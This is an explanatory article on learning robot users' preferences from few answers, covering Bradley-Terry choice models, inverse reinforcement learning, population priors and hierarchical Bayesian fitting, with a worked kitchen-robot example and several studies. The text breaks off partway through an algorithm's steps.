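# Population priors and meta-learned reward functions for adapting robots to new users from few answers

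## Why a robot has to learn each user's wishes from few answers

A population prior is a statistical summary of what many earlier users wanted from a robot. A robot can use it as a first guess about a new user, then correct the guess with that person's own answers. The technique belongs to reward learning, a field between robotics and machine learning in which researchers infer people's goals from their actions and choices. Researchers use it because a robot needs information about a person to suit them, and most people will answer only a limited number of questions.

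Suppose a robot fetches things for someone who is cooking. In a small kitchen, its fastest route passes close to the cook, so it must choose between moving quickly and keeping its distance. Ana is usually in a hurry and doesn't mind the robot coming close, while Ben would rather wait longer and have the robot stay well away from him.

The example is realistic. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) studied ways of learning people's wishes about a robot's movement speed, its standoff distance and how often it notifies them, using a mobile robot in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. The intended users live with paralysis, and one of the study's two hypotheses was that the burden of answering questions could be reduced. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022) measured the same trade-off for people out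 walking, whose comfort rose with the distance at which a robot passed and fell with its speed. Those results are averages, so a designer can learn little from them about how long Ben would wait for an extra half metre. Companies are now taking robots into homes, where such differences matter. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reported on a San Francisco firm that is betting on humanoids for a home cleaning service.

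### Putting a preference into numbers

A reward function is a rule that scores robot behaviour, where a higher score means closer to what the user wants. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum. The designer picks some measurable features of behaviour, and each feature gets a reward weight, a number for how much the user cares about it. For the kitchen robot:

R = (speed weight × speed) + (distance weight × distance)

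Suppose Ana's weights are 5 for speed and 2 for distance, and Ben's are 2 and 4, where distance is the closest the robot comes to the cook. The robot can deliver the salt with a quick pass, at 0.9 m/s and 0.4 m from the cook, or a wide pass, at 0.5 m/s and 1.0 m away. With Ana's weights, the quick pass scores 5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 = 5.3 and the wide pass 4.5. With Ben's, the quick pass scores 3.4 and the wide pass 5.0.

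This weighted sum has been standard for two decades, and *CRED* (2026), a recent method for choosing what to ask users, still assumes it. It oversimplifies people's preferences. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) cites experiments in which pedestrians wanted more room from a faster robot, so the value of an extra metre depends on the robot's speed, but the weighted sum treats it as fixed. A designer can often fix this by adding a feature that combines distance and speed. Brown and Niekum (2017) point out in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the features themselves may be nonlinear, so a weighted sum of them need not limit what the reward can express. However, someone still has to think of the right features.

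Ben can't tell a robot his weights, because he doesn't know them. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes the same difficulty in driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off different aims. Robots therefore collect indirect evidence, mostly from demonstrations and preference queries. In a demonstration, the user performs the task or steers the robot through it. In a preference query, the robot shows the user two behaviours and asks which is better. Each reply to a query is an answer, and answers are the natural unit for measuring a user's effort.

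To learn from an answer, the robot needs a model of how answers come about. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and applies equally to chess players and wines. For two behaviours A and B:

P(user prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference in reward between the two options. For Ana, the quick pass has a reward 0.8 higher than the alternative, so she picks it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.69. For Ben, its reward is 1.6 lower, so the probability is 0.17. If the rewards are equal, each option has a probability of 0.5.

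In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the formula to pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, using a neural network in place of the weighted sum. They compared the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. People sometimes press the wrong button however large the gap in reward, so the researchers adjusted the formula to assume that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 95%. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) starts from the same basic formula in its work on robot arms.

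The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. If Ana's weights were 10 and 4, the same behaviours would be best for her, but she would pick the quick pass 83% of the time. Users with larger weights answer more consistently.

### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward under a given reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. The field's central difficulty is that this set usually contains many reward functions.

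Real demonstrators are also clumsy. If the robot assumed that every demonstration was perfect, a single detour around a dropped spoon could rule out the user's true reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a principled way around this. They required the model's predicted behaviour to match the demonstrator's on average, feature by feature. Many probability distributions over paths meet that requirement, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond the match. It has a simple form:

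P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths. Better behaviour is exponentially more likely: each extra point of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. Bad behaviour becomes rare without becoming impossible. Give the kitchen robot a third option, a middle pass at 0.7 m/s and 0.7 m, and Ana's scores are 5.3, 4.9 and 4.5. If she steered the robot herself, the model would expect the quick pass 47% of the time, the middle pass 32% and the wide pass 21%. The odds of quick against wide are 2.2 to 1, the same as in her answer to the query, because the Bradley-Terry formula is this rule applied to two options.

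Demonstrations have two weaknesses that no formula removes. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, observe that steering a many-jointed arm by remote control is hard, and that people may not want a robot to behave as they do. They cite a finding that people want their autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves. Similarly, Ben may squeeze past others in his own kitchen every day and still dislike it when a robot does the same. Preference queries avoid both problems because the user judges the robot's own behaviour. However, Palan and colleagues describe queries as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations, and a choice between two options carries at most one bit.

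### What a few answers leave open

Bayes' rule combines the evidence with whatever the robot's designer knew beforehand. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to rewards, and in the case of answers it reads:

P(weights | answers) ∝ P(answers | weights) × P(weights)

The posterior probability of each set of weights is the product of two factors, scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The first factor is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the user's answers given those weights. The second is the prior, the probability of those weights before the user has answered anything.

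Ramachandran and Amir wanted a distribution over rewards because a single best guess hides the other rewards that could explain the same behaviour. In their small example, an agent keeps returning to one state. At least three rewards could explain this, because the valuable state could be that one or either of two others it leads to. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives a household example in which somebody places a vase at the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup.

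Answers leave the same kind of gap. Suppose a new user, Cleo, picks the wide pass, and assume for now that she never makes a mistake. The wide pass is 0.6 m further away and 0.4 m/s slower, so the robot learns only that 0.6 × her distance weight exceeds 0.4 × her speed weight. Any pair of weights still fits if the distance weight is more than two thirds of the speed weight. Ben's weights fit, and so do those of somebody who would like the robot to move slowly along the far wall.

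More answers narrow the range of wishes a user might have, but slowly when there is much to learn. Ten answers to two-option questions can distinguish at most 1,024 cases. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robot arms, lists 37 preferences, among them speeding up, slowing down, keeping away from the stove and picking things up by the handle. If each were a yes or no, they would combine in about 137 billion ways, including contradictory ones.

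People also make mistakes, which slows learning further. The table shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to three candidates for Cleo's weights, each with equal prior probability, after she picks the wide pass once and after she picks it three times.

| Candidate weights (speed, distance) | Chance of picking the wide pass | Posterior after 1 answer | Posterior after 3 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
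| Ana's (5, 2) | 31% | 18% | 4% |
| Halfway (3.5, 3) | 60% | 34% | 26% |
| Ben's (2, 4) | 83% | 48% | 70% |

Three answers in perfect agreement still leave a 30% chance that Cleo is not like Ben, and this with three candidates and two features.

### One reward, many rewards, or a shared start

The simplest way to serve many users is to give them all the same reward. Ziebart and colleagues did this for 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. From more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces, they learned one set of weights for road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. Taxi drivers in one city presumably want much the same thing, but cooks may have different preferences. The average of Ana's and Ben's weights is the halfway candidate in the table,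 which scores the wide pass at 4.75 and the quick pass at 4.35. A robot with that reward always takes the wide pass, so Ana always waits longer for the salt than she would like.

The opposite approach is to learn a separate reward for each user from that user alone. This avoids averaging away anyone's wishes, but the robot has to learn each reward from scratch, which can take many answers. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human answers for each simulated robot task. With fewer answers, the reward estimates become erratic.

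*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training a simulated walking robot: one policy for all users, a separate policy for each user, and a small set of policies for groups of similar users. The 30 users were scripted, meaning programs that answer from a known reward function, and each labelled 50 or 100 short clips of the robot as good or bad. With three or five groups, users were better off on average than under either other approach, and so were the worst-off 30%. The single reward was hard to learn because users' labels conflicted, and the individual rewards had too little data. The result is good evidence about scarce data but weaker evidence about people, because the scripted users differed in only three reward weights and the paper leaves real users and physical robots to future work.

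Some evidence from real people supports this. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) had 12 participants teach a simulated robot arm how its distance from a person should depend on the sharpness of the utensil it carries. Six wanted roughly the same thing, and the other six described five different variations on it. For distance from a hot stove, the split was seven and five. The sample is small, and the researchers grouped the preferences afterwards from the participants' own descriptions. If wishes are generally spread like this, a single reward would fail about half the users, while fully separate rewards would ignore what the other half have in common.

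A shared prior starts the robot's estimate from what users have in common. Brown and colleagues used a uniform prior but noted that other priors could encode knowledge about the task or the demonstrator. Palan and colleagues built their prior from the user's own demonstrations. A population prior is built from other people's data, that of the training users. Bayes' rule then uses the new user's answers to move the estimate away from the population's, a compromise that statisticians call partial pooling.

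Suppose 70% of the robot's earlier users were like Ben, 20% were halfway between Ben and Ana, and 10% were like Ana. If Cleo picks the wide pass once, the probability that she is like Ben rises to 79%, higher than three answers could raise it if the robot had started with equal probabilities for the three types. Now suppose Cleo is like Ana and keeps picking the quick pass. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the behaviour with the best expected result is the one that is optimal for the average reward under the posterior. A robot that follows this rule and starts with equal probabilities switches to the quick pass after her first answer. If it starts with the population prior, it switches only after her third.

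The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from Bayes' rule. For any such system, we therefore need to ask how many fewer answers the robot needs from people who resemble the training users when it starts from a shared prior. We also need to ask which people the prior serves badly, and for how long.

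## Choosing which users to learn from, and how many

A population prior can capture only the differences that appear in its training data. Suppose the designer of the kitchen robot asks Ana about ten jobs, from fetching the salt to closing a drawer. The ten reward functions will differ in which object should move and where it should end up, but all will put a high weight on speed, because Ana is always in a hurry. A prior fitted to them will allow little variation in that weight, so the robot will learn an eleventh job quickly but adapt slowly to Ben. If the designer instead asks ten people about one job, the robot will adapt quickly to a new person but learn a new job slowly.

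### Tasks or people

Much of the published work on adapting robots from few answers varies only the task. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) trained a reward function for a simulated robot arm on ten tasks from a benchmark that includes opening doors, closing windows and pushing blocks. The arm then learned most of six new tasks with a twentieth of the answers that an earlier method had used. A program produced the training answers by looking up each task's true reward, so the prior reflected no person's preferences. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also adapts to new tasks, with a method that tolerates mistakes in the answers. These results are good evidence that a robot can learn a new task from few answers. Because nothing in the training data varied from person to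 person, they are only weak evidence that it can learn a new person's wishes that way.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, kept the task fixed and varied the users. In one task, a robot arm fed simulated users with a spoon, and the users differed in how much they minded speed, force and spilled food. The arm already knew how to feed someone, so it needed the answers only to learn preferences. In simulation, it succeeded in 83% to 88% of feeding trials after adapting to a user, while a method that had to learn most of the task from the same 5,000 answers succeeded in about 40%. However, the robot reused only its knowledge of the task across users, and learned each user's reward from that user alone.

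To learn a prior over both people and jobs, a designer needs several people to answer questions about each of several jobs. If Ana answers only about the salt and Ben only about the drawer, the designer can't tell whether their rewards differ because of the people or the jobs.

### Does the new user come from the same population?

A prior learned over people rests on an assumption called exchangeability. Before anyone has answered, the robot has no reason to treat the new user differently from a training user, so swapping any two of them would not change its probabilities. The assumption holds if the designer picks the training users at random from the same population as the new user. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) build it into their analysis by drawing all users from one distribution, but they caution that this distribution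 may not represent the people the system will serve.

Recruitment often breaks the assumption that new users resemble the people a prior was learned from. The 25 participants in the *CRED* user study came from a university campus and were 20 to 39 years old, and 18 were men. The feeding study by Wang and colleagues included eight real people with a mean age of 28, though many people who need help with eating are much older. A prior built from these participants would mostly describe young adults. Neither study set out to build a population prior, and a small convenience sample is reasonable for testing a method.

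Recruiting more of the same people doesn't show what other groups prefer. Suppose 70% of students would choose the quick pass, but only 20% of people over 75. With 1,000 students, the designer can estimate the students' figure to within about three percentage points and still know nothing about the older group. Survey researchers correct a skewed sample by giving extra weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this works only if the sample contains enough of them. Two older volunteers are too few for a reliable estimate of their group's preferences, however heavily their answers are weighted.

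If the new user is very different from the training users, the prior may be worse than having none. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward function trained from scratch to do better than an adapted one when a new task is far from the training tasks, and the same reasoning applies to people.

### How many people, and how many answers from each

Suppose the designer can afford 1,000 answers. They could come from 1,000 people or from 20, and Barreto and colleagues proved a bound that helps with the choice. Take a model that predicts users' answers, and give each prediction a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 is a perfect prediction. The designer can measure the model's average loss on the training users but cares about its average loss over the whole population. With m training users giving n answers each, the gap between these two averages is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

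ε = (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the within-user variance, which is how much the loss varies between one user's answers, averaged over users. B is the between-user variance, which is how much the average loss differs from one user to another. Extra answers from the same users shrink only the term W/n. With few users, some error therefore remains however many answers each of them gives, because once a user has given many answers, another one doesn't help predict a different user.

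Take W = 0.04, B = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, so that g = ln 40 = 3.69. For 1,000 people with one answer each, W/n + B = 0.06 and

ε = (3.69 + √(13.6 + 3,984)) / 3,000 = 0.022

For 20 people with 50 answers each, W/n + B = 0.0208 and

ε = (3.69 + √(13.6 + 27.6)) / 60 = 0.168

The table adds two designs in between, and a last row for 20 people who never stop answering.

| Training users | Answers from each | Bound on the gap | Standard error |
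|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.087 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.168 | 0.032 |
| 20 | unlimited | 0.167 | 0.032 |

The bound exaggerates the contrast between rows. For 20 users, it would be 0.12 even if W and B, and therefore the true gap, were zero. The standard error, √((W/n + B)/m), is a better guide to the typical size of the gap. It grows about fourfold from the top row to the fourth, while the bound grows more than sevenfold. By both measures, asking more people is better than getting more answers from each.

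The formula also applies only to a model that the designer fixed before seeing the answers. A model fitted to those answers tends to look better on them than it is. Barreto and colleagues give a second, looser bound for models fitted this way.

### Why each person has to answer more than once

Collecting only one answer from each person would be a poor design for a population prior, even though it gives the lowest bound for a fixed budget. The prior has to describe how reward functions differ between people, and one answer, like Cleo's first choice of the wide pass, reveals very little about a person's reward function.

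Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) proved a strong version of this in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*. In their model, each user has an ideal option described by d numbers and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Users have different ideals but share a measure of closeness, which the designer wants to learn from their combined answers. If each user gives d answers or fewer, the designer can learn nothing about the shared measure, even from infinitely many users, for almost any set of options. Each new user adds d unknowns, and their first d answers go towards estimating those.

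*One for All* (2022) shows that when K users share the work, each must give at least d + D/K answers on average, where d is the number of features and D = d(d + 1)/2 is the number of unknowns in the shared measure. With ten features, a single user would have to give at least 65 answers, while 55 users would have to give at least 11 each on average. These numbers assume that users report exactly how much better one option is, and a plain choice between two options carries less information. Each user needs to give only a few answers if the options fall into groups whose members differ in only a few features. For example, one person can compare passes that differ in speed and distance while another compares ways of holding a knife.

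The designer also has to record which answers came from the same person. If a pool of anonymous answers is split evenly between the quick pass and the wide pass, half the users may always want the quick pass and half the wide pass, or everyone may be indifferent and pick at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that no analysis of anonymous two-way choices can distinguish these cases. Personalisation would help a great deal if the users are divided but not if they are indifferent.

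Asking some users the same question twice separates lasting disagreement between users from noise in their answers. In a population made up half of people like Ana and half of people like Ben, two randomly chosen people would disagree about the passes 49% of the time. One person asked twice would give two different answers 35% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the gap between these two rates measures the lasting disagreement. Here it is 14 percentage points, and it would be zero if every user answered at random. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent, but people remember what they chose a minute ago, so the designer should space the repeats out. A "no preference" button also helps, because it separates indifference from a forced guess.

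Learning from one answer per user can even favor the wrong option. Suppose 70% of users prefer the quick pass by 1 point of reward and 30% prefer the wide pass by 4 points. The wide pass has an average reward half a point higher, but under the Bradley-Terry model the quick pass wins 52% of the choices, because a strong preference still counts as only one vote. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous answers, but that a second answer from each user is enough for an approximate correction.

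The number of repeated comparisons needed from each user depends on the method of analysis. Aiyer and Shao (2026) studied how to rank options by average reward when users differ, in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*. When the gap between two options' averages is half as large, a naive method needs about four times as many repeats per user, but the best methods need only a fixed number more. Real datasets often have few answers per person. Aiyer and Shao cite LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. Its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

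Recording which user gave each answer is unnecessary in one special case. In a toy example, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovers two annotators' separate preferences from unlabelled answers by assuming the correct model of how they produced the data. A robot's designer will rarely know that much about the users in advance. Labelling each answer with an arbitrary user number is much easier, and it needn't reveal who the person is.

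For the kitchen robot, which has only two reward weights to learn, 200 people with five answers each seems like a sensible compromise. It keeps most of the benefit of a large sample and leaves room for some of the five questions to be repeats.

### Scripted and real users

Many experiments avoid the cost of recruitment by using scripted users. The researcher then knows each user's true reward and can change the number of users or how much they disagree. In their main experiments on chatbot replies, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 features, such as a reply's length and its number of adverbs. Each scripted user liked or disliked each feature, which allows 8,192 different users. The researchers tested their model on 500 users left out of training, a number few laboratories could recruit for one condition.

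The disadvantage is that the researcher also invents the population. Barreto and colleagues drew each like or dislike independently, so a user's first 12 tastes don't help predict the thirteenth. Real people who want the robot to keep its distance may well want it to move slowly too, and a population prior could use that link to learn a user's preferences from fewer answers. A scripted population can therefore make a prior look less useful than it would be with real people, though it can also make it look more useful if the scripted users fall into neater groups than real people do.

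Scripted users are also usually too easy to question. Kim and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding five kinds of error, which changed 16% or 28% of the labels, and their method mostly kept its advantage. But they still had to choose the kinds and rates of error. When Hejna and Sadigh tested their method with people, the questions it ranked as most informative often showed two movements that looked identical to a person, a problem that scripted users don't have. They added a button for skipping a question, but users still gave inconsistent answers.

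People will also answer fewer questions than scripted users can. Wang and colleagues asked each type of scripted user 5,000 questions per task, which would take a person about seven hours at five seconds a question. Their real participants gave 200 answers each, ten about movements of the physical arm and 190 about videos. Scripted users are good for finding faults in a method and for comparing designs under stated assumptions, but the variances W and B have to be estimated from real people's answers. A small pilot study with repeated questions can give a first estimate of both.

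### A language model's common sense as a ready-made prior

A designer who has no training users could describe the quick pass and the wide pass to a language model, ask which one a cook would prefer, and treat its replies as answers from training users. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it about what people like and dislike, and they can predict that most cooks would object to a robot swinging a knife past them. Using a model this way costs almost nothing, and the designer can ask about situations that no recruit has seen.

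A population prior has to describe how people differ, but common sense mostly concerns what they agree on. A language model's best guess about a typical cook gives the designer a centre for the prior but no reliable figure for its spread. Barreto and colleagues tested whether two 2024 language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, could predict a user's answer from ten of that user's other answers. Neither did better than chance, while the researchers' own model, trained on other users' answers, was right about 70% of the time. This is weak evidence about how today's models would do with real people, because newer models have replaced both and the scripted users had arbitrary tastes, such as a dislike of adverbs, that common sense does little to predict.

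A prior taken from a language model also reflects some population, though nobody chose it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured how closely seven openly available reward models match the opinions of 60 demographic groups. Reward models are language models trained further on people's preferences, and developers use them to score chatbots' replies. Elle had each model score the possible answers to questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared them with each group's real answers. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They differed in how well they matched people overall but ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. This agreement was strongest for income groups (0.91) and almost absent for citizenship groups (0.05).

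If different models share a bias, a designer can't remove it by averaging them. Elle also tried prompting the models to take a particular group's view and found no evidence that this overcame their biases. The survey questions were about subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships, so a model's bias about how close a robot should come to a cook could be quite different. To measure that bias, the designer would have to ask real people the same questions as the model, including people from groups that campus recruitment tends to miss.

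## Fitting a hierarchical Bayesian prior over reward weights

A designer who has collected answers from 200 people can turn them into a population prior by fitting a hierarchical Bayesian model. Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch (2005), in *Hierarchical Bayes Models*, a guide for market researchers, describe it as two models joined together, one for how each person behaves and one for how people differ. For the kitchen robot, this gives three levels:

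- Population: each reward weight has a mean μ and a standard deviation τ across users.
- Users: each user's weights are a random draw from that population.
- Answers: each user's answers depend on that user's weights, with some randomness, through the Bradley-Terry formula.

The designer sees only the answers and uses Bayes' rule to infer the other two levels. The training users' answers give estimates of μ and τ, which define the prior for a new user.

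### One weight, worked through

Suppose the robot knows that Cleo's speed weight is 6 and needs only her distance weight, w. To keep the algebra simple, treat each answer as a direct but noisy reading of w, with errors of standard deviation σ. If n answers have the average ȳ, Bayes' rule gives

log P(w | answers) = −(w − μ)² / 2τ² − n(w − ȳ)² / 2σ² + constant

The prior contributes the first term and the answers contribute the second. The most probable w is where the slope of this curve is zero:

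(μ − w) / τ² + n(ȳ − w) / σ² = 0

Multiplying by σ² and writing n0 for σ²/τ² leads to

estimate = (n × ȳ + n0 × μ) / (n + n0)

The prior therefore has the same effect as n0 extra answers, all equal to the population mean. This number, the prior strength, is large when answers are noisy or users are very similar. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of σ/√(n + n0).

In this example, σ = 2 and τ = 1, so n0 = 4. The population mean is 3, and Cleo's answers average 5. The last column of the table uses the two passes from before. The wide pass is better for Cleo if 0.6w > 0.4 × 6, which is true when her distance weight w is above 4.

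| Cleo's answers | Population's share of the estimate | Estimated weight | Standard deviation | Chance that the wide pass is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.0 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 4.0 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 12 | 25% | 4.5 | 0.50 | 84% |

After 12 answers, the estimate is still half a point below the average of Cleo's own answers, and the gap would be wider for someone further from the population mean.

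The formula also covers the two simpler approaches. If τ is close to zero, n0 is very large and the robot uses the same reward for everyone. If τ is very large, n0 is close to zero and the robot learns each user's reward from that user alone. The data determine where partial pooling falls between these extremes.

With several features, the population also has a covariance for each pair of weights, which measures how they vary together. Suppose speed and distance weights have equal spreads and a correlation of −0.6. When the robot learns that a user's distance weight is one point above average, it should lower its estimate of that user's speed weight by 0.6 points, even without asking about speed.

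### Estimating how much users differ

The training users' average answers vary for two reasons: people differ, and their answers are noisy. With n answers from each user,

variance of the users' averages = τ² + σ²/n

If each of the 200 people answers five times and σ = 2, noise contributes σ²/5 = 0.8 to the variance of their averages. If that variance is 1.8, then τ² = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 and n0 = σ²/τ² = 4. A designer who forgot to subtract the noise would set n0 to 2.2, and the robot would give too much weight to each new user's first few answers.

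This subtraction works for readings but not directly for choices. In *Multi-Task Preference Learning with an Application to Hearing-Aid Personalization*, Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes (2009) used expectation maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It first estimates each training user's weights, and the uncertainty in each estimate, under the current guess at the population. It then updates that guess by setting τ² to the variance between the users' estimates plus the average uncertainty within them. In the example above, a first guess of τ² = 2 becomes 1.49, then 1.28, and settles at 1.

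Empirical Bayes uses the single best values of μ and τ as if they were certain. The alternative is to put a prior on μ and τ, called a hyperprior, and average over all the values that are plausible given the training data. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) did this in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. Birlutiu and colleagues used a hyperprior to stabilize the estimates, but still ended with single best values.

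With 200 training users, the choice between empirical Bayes and a full hyperprior hardly matters. The estimate of τ² has a standard error of about 0.18, so n0 is probably between 3.4 and 4.9. With ten users, the same calculation puts n0 between about 2 and 26, and empirical Bayes ignores that uncertainty by fixing a single value. A full hyperprior lets a new user's answers correct a poor guess about how much people vary. Suppose the training data leave τ = 0.5 and τ = 2 equally plausible, and a new user's four answers average 3 points above the population mean. Such answers are much more likely if τ = 2, so the probability of that value rises to 88%, and averaging over both values gives an estimate 2.2 points above the mean. Empirical Bayes with a compromise of τ = 1 would give only 1.5.

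### When the answers are choices

Users answer preference queries by choosing between options, so the robot never reads w directly. Suppose it shows Cleo two passes, one 1 m further away and 0.5 m/s slower than the other. The difference in reward is w − 3, and she picks the more distant pass with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w − 3))). Her answer carries information p(1 − p) about w, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when she is indifferent. A direct reading with σ = 2 carries the same amount, so n0 = 4 is about right for this query and for users near the population mean. If the passes differed by half as much in both distance and speed, each answer would carry a quarter of the information and n0 would be 16. The prior strength n0 therefore depends on the questions as well as on the population.

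The posterior is now a bell curve multiplied by several S-shaped curves, and no formula gives its mean. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a bell curve that has the same peak and the same curvature there. If Cleo picks the more distant pass four times out of four, the function to maximise is

4 log p − (w − 3)² / 2

A numerical search finds the peak at w = 4.04, where p = 0.74. The curvature is 4p(1 − p) + 1 = 1.77, so the standard deviation is 1/√1.77 = 0.75. Exact numerical integration gives a mean of 4.10 and a standard deviation of 0.77, so the approximation is good even with four answers. Birlutiu and colleagues explain that the approximation works because the posterior is close to the bell-shaped prior when there are few answers and approaches a bell curve when there are many. They also describe a second approximation, expectation propagation, which adds the answers one at a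 time and matches the mean and variance after each.

Sampling doesn't require assuming a shape for the posterior. In the simplest method, the computer draws thousands of candidate sets of weights from the prior and counts each in proportion to the probability it gives to the user's answers. With many weights or answers, this wastes computation because almost every candidate fits badly. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods search more efficiently. In Metropolis-Hastings, a common version, the computer starts with one candidate and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts any change that raises the posterior probability, and accepts a change that halves the probability half the time. The candidates it passes through form a sample from the posterior.

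To fit the full three-level model, the computer alternates between sampling every user's weights given the population parameters and sampling the population parameters given every user's weights. Allenby and colleagues credit sampling methods of this kind, which arrived in marketing in the early 1990s, with making hierarchical models practical in that field.

### Asking each person fewer questions

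Market researchers faced the problem of estimating a person's preferences from few answers before robot designers did. In conjoint analysis, people judge hypothetical products, and the researcher infers how much each person values each attribute. These values, called partworths, are equivalent to reward weights. Ordinary least-squares regression needs more answers from each person than there are attributes, so a complex product requires a long questionnaire, which lowers response rates and may bias the answers.

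Lenk and colleagues (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, wanted to shorten conjoint questionnaires. They randomly deleted some of people's answers to a full questionnaire and fitted a hierarchical model to the rest. The model could still estimate a person's partworths when too few answers remained for least squares to estimate them at all. Partial pooling makes this possible by using the population to estimate whatever a person's own answers leave undetermined. *Analysis of Choice‐Based Conjoint Data Using A Hierarchical Logit Model* describes the choice-based version as a standard tool in marketing and economics, usually with 8 to 16 choices from each person.

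Lenk and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed budget when everyone judges the same products. When people differ a lot compared with the noise in their answers, meaning n0 is small, it is best to recruit more people and ask each one fewer questions. In a simple case where recruiting a person costs as much as c answers, asking each person √(c × n0) questions gives the most precise estimate of the population mean. With n0 = 4 and a recruitment cost of nine answers, that is six questions each.

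Conjoint analysis usually assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features. Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes (2009), in *Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, dropped that assumption when modeling people's choices of hearing-aid settings. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to get similar values, so the designer needn't decide in advance how sound features combine. The model keeps the same three levels but replaces each user's weights with a function.

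Their data came from 14 people with normal hearing and 18 with impaired hearing, each of whom compared 576 pairs of sounds. The researchers left out one person at a time, learned a prior from the rest of that person's group, and tested how well it predicted the left-out person's choices. They compared it with a flat prior, which contains no information about anyone. When the two priors led to different predictions, the learned prior was right significantly more often, especially after few answers. The predictions differed less often as answers accumulated.

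This is good evidence for the method, because the answers came from real people and each test person was new to the model. However, the measure counts only the cases where two models disagree. If they disagree on 10% of predictions and one is right in 70% of those cases, its overall accuracy is only four percentage points higher. The researchers also separated the two hearing groups by hand, and suggested finding such groups automatically.

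Two later papers build on this model. *Efficiently Learning the Preferences of People* (Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes, 2013) combines the learned prior with a method for choosing which questions to ask. *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues) adds a step that finds a small number of dimensions along which users differ.

### From answers to demonstrations

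Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf applied the three-level model to inverse reinforcement learning, where the data are demonstrations. The tasks in their model can be one person pursuing several goals or several people doing the same job with different preferences, and the same mathematics covers both cases. The model extends their single-task method from *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011).

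They proposed two priors. The first covers rewards and the demonstrator's consistency. Each reward function divides a total of 1 among the possible states of the world, and a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution for such divisions, describes how this varies across demonstrators. A separate number, c, says how consistently the demonstrator chooses good actions:

P(action) ∝ exp(c × Q)

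where Q is the total future reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Because the rewards always add up to 1, their size can't be confused with the demonstrator's consistency, as can happen with unrestricted weights. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses a similar combination to personalise AI models, with a Dirichlet prior over reward weights and a separate number for consistency.

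To fit this model, the simplest of their algorithms repeats the following steps K times:

1. Draw a population from the hyperprior, meaning one set of parameters for the distributions of rewards and of c.
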